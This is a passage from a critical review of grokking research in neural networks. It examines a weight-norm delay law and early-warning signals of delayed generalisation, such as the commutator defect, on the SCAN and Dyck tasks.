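The derivation of the delay law treats the network's output as linear in its weights. The paper says this requires a width well above 2,000, but the transformers had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the approximation still works because V followed an exponential curve almost perfectly. But weight decay shrinks V exponentially whether or not the output is linear in the weights, so the fit doesn't support the approximation.

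They also derived the law for plain gradient descent, but in their experiments with λ = 1, weight decay overwhelmed learning from the start, and models trained this way never memorised the training set. The evidence for the law therefore comes only from experiments with AdamW.

Their strongest theoretical claim is that, under weight decay, generalisation can be delayed only if the norm is larger at memorisation than afterwards. The proof assumes that the test loss stays high because the norm is still too large, which already implies that the norm must shrink before the network generalises. The proof therefore does not rule out delays with other causes. Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked while their norm increased, but they were trained without weight decay, so the theorem does not apply to them.

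Truong and colleagues present their sparse parity results as a successful prediction. In all 15 runs, the norm rose after memorisation and the networks generalised no later than they memorised. The result is consistent with the claim but hardly tests it, because a proper test needs networks that generalise late.

Experiments with a fixed norm come closer to testing the delay law. *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, by the first author of the delay-law paper, held the norm constant throughout training, so the norm ratio was 1 and the formula would give no delay. The networks still took about 17,000 steps to generalise, and longer at larger norms. Unless they also took that long to memorise, something other than a shrinking norm must have delayed generalisation. This is evidence against the norm as the general explanation of the delay, but not against the theorem, because fixing the norm changes the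 training procedure.

### Early-warning signals

Notsawo and colleagues proposed in 2023 that certain oscillations in the loss early in training indicate that a network will grok later. These oscillations would help an experimenter decide which runs to continue, but they do not predict when the network will generalise.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a signal called the commutator defect. Take two small batches of training examples, A and B. Update the weights on A and then on B, go back, and update on B and then on A. The defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two updates:

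defect = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| |ηg_B|),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. It is zero if the order makes no difference, and it grows as the loss surface becomes more curved. The warning comes when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

Xu tested this on two tasks outside modular arithmetic. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a transformer trained on only 50 strings of brackets gives the nesting depth at each position in a string. Xu dates generalisation to the first of three consecutive checks with at least 98% test accuracy.

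The warning came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalised, and never came in the other. For Dyck, the published table shows an early warning in all 15 runs that generalised, although the count in the text is 14. The warning came 800 to 112,000 steps before generalisation on SCAN and 200 to 65,000 steps before it on Dyck.

These leads say little about when the network will generalise. In six of the runs, the warning came at exactly step 1,000:

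| Task | Learning rate | Warning | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.0005 | step 1,000 | step 1,800 |
| SCAN | 0.0001 | step 1,000 | step 7,200 |
| SCAN | 0.00005 | step 1,000 | step 14,500 |
| Dyck | 0.003 | step 1,000 | step 1,200 |
| Dyck | 0.0005 | step 1,000 | step 10,800 |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | step 1,000 | step 44,000 |

The learning rate, which the experimenter knows beforehand, orders these times better than the warning does.

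Xu defines the lead as the grokking time T minus the time of the warning, fits it on SCAN with the formula 0.149 × T^1.18, and reports an R² of 0.99. The formula cannot forecast the grokking time, because it takes that time as its input. The close fit is to be expected, because the warning nearly always comes early, which makes the lead close to T in slow runs. For the slowest SCAN run, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, although the run generalised after only 115,000. Xu did not test the formula on runs left out of the fit.

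The lead also depends on the definition of generalisation. When Xu used the first step with 95% test accuracy in a second analysis, the average lead at one learning rate fell from about 4,700 to 800 steps on Dyck and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. In one unstable Dyck run, the warning came at step 900, just when test accuracy first passed 98%. Accuracy then fluctuated, and the run met the stricter criterion only at step 11,900, so Xu lists a lead of 11,000 steps.

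### False alarms

Xu reports no false positives, but this means only that none of the six control networks without weight decay generalised. A false-alarm rate would count how many of them triggered the warning. Earlier modular arithmetic experiments suggest that some could, because curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in control networks that never generalised. The warning requires only a tenfold rise, but it also requires the defect to exceed 20.

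Xu also tried to change the signal directly. On Dyck, a single push that increased the defect cut the grokking time by roughly half, while suppressing the related part of the gradient delayed generalisation. On SCAN, networks with added noise generalised at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for untreated networks in the same experiment. But untreated networks at the same learning rate had generalised after about 7,000 steps in the main sweep, so the benefit on SCAN is doubtful. On modular arithmetic, increasing the defect had no effect.

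Spectral signals describe how training movements or network features divide among a few main directions or frequencies. Their timing relative to generalisation varies by task. Xu measured the share of the weights' total movement that lay along its main direction. In one Dyck run, this share peaked at step 600, before the network generalised at step 2,900. On SCAN, it kept rising through generalisation and gave no early warning.

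*At-Grok Is Not Converged* describes two other detectors from 2026. Sivasankar's measure of agreement on frequencies signalled grokking about 500 to 3,000 steps in advance on modular addition. A spectral method by Wang, Ying and Kanamori distinguishes runs that will grok from runs that will not. Lowering its alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.
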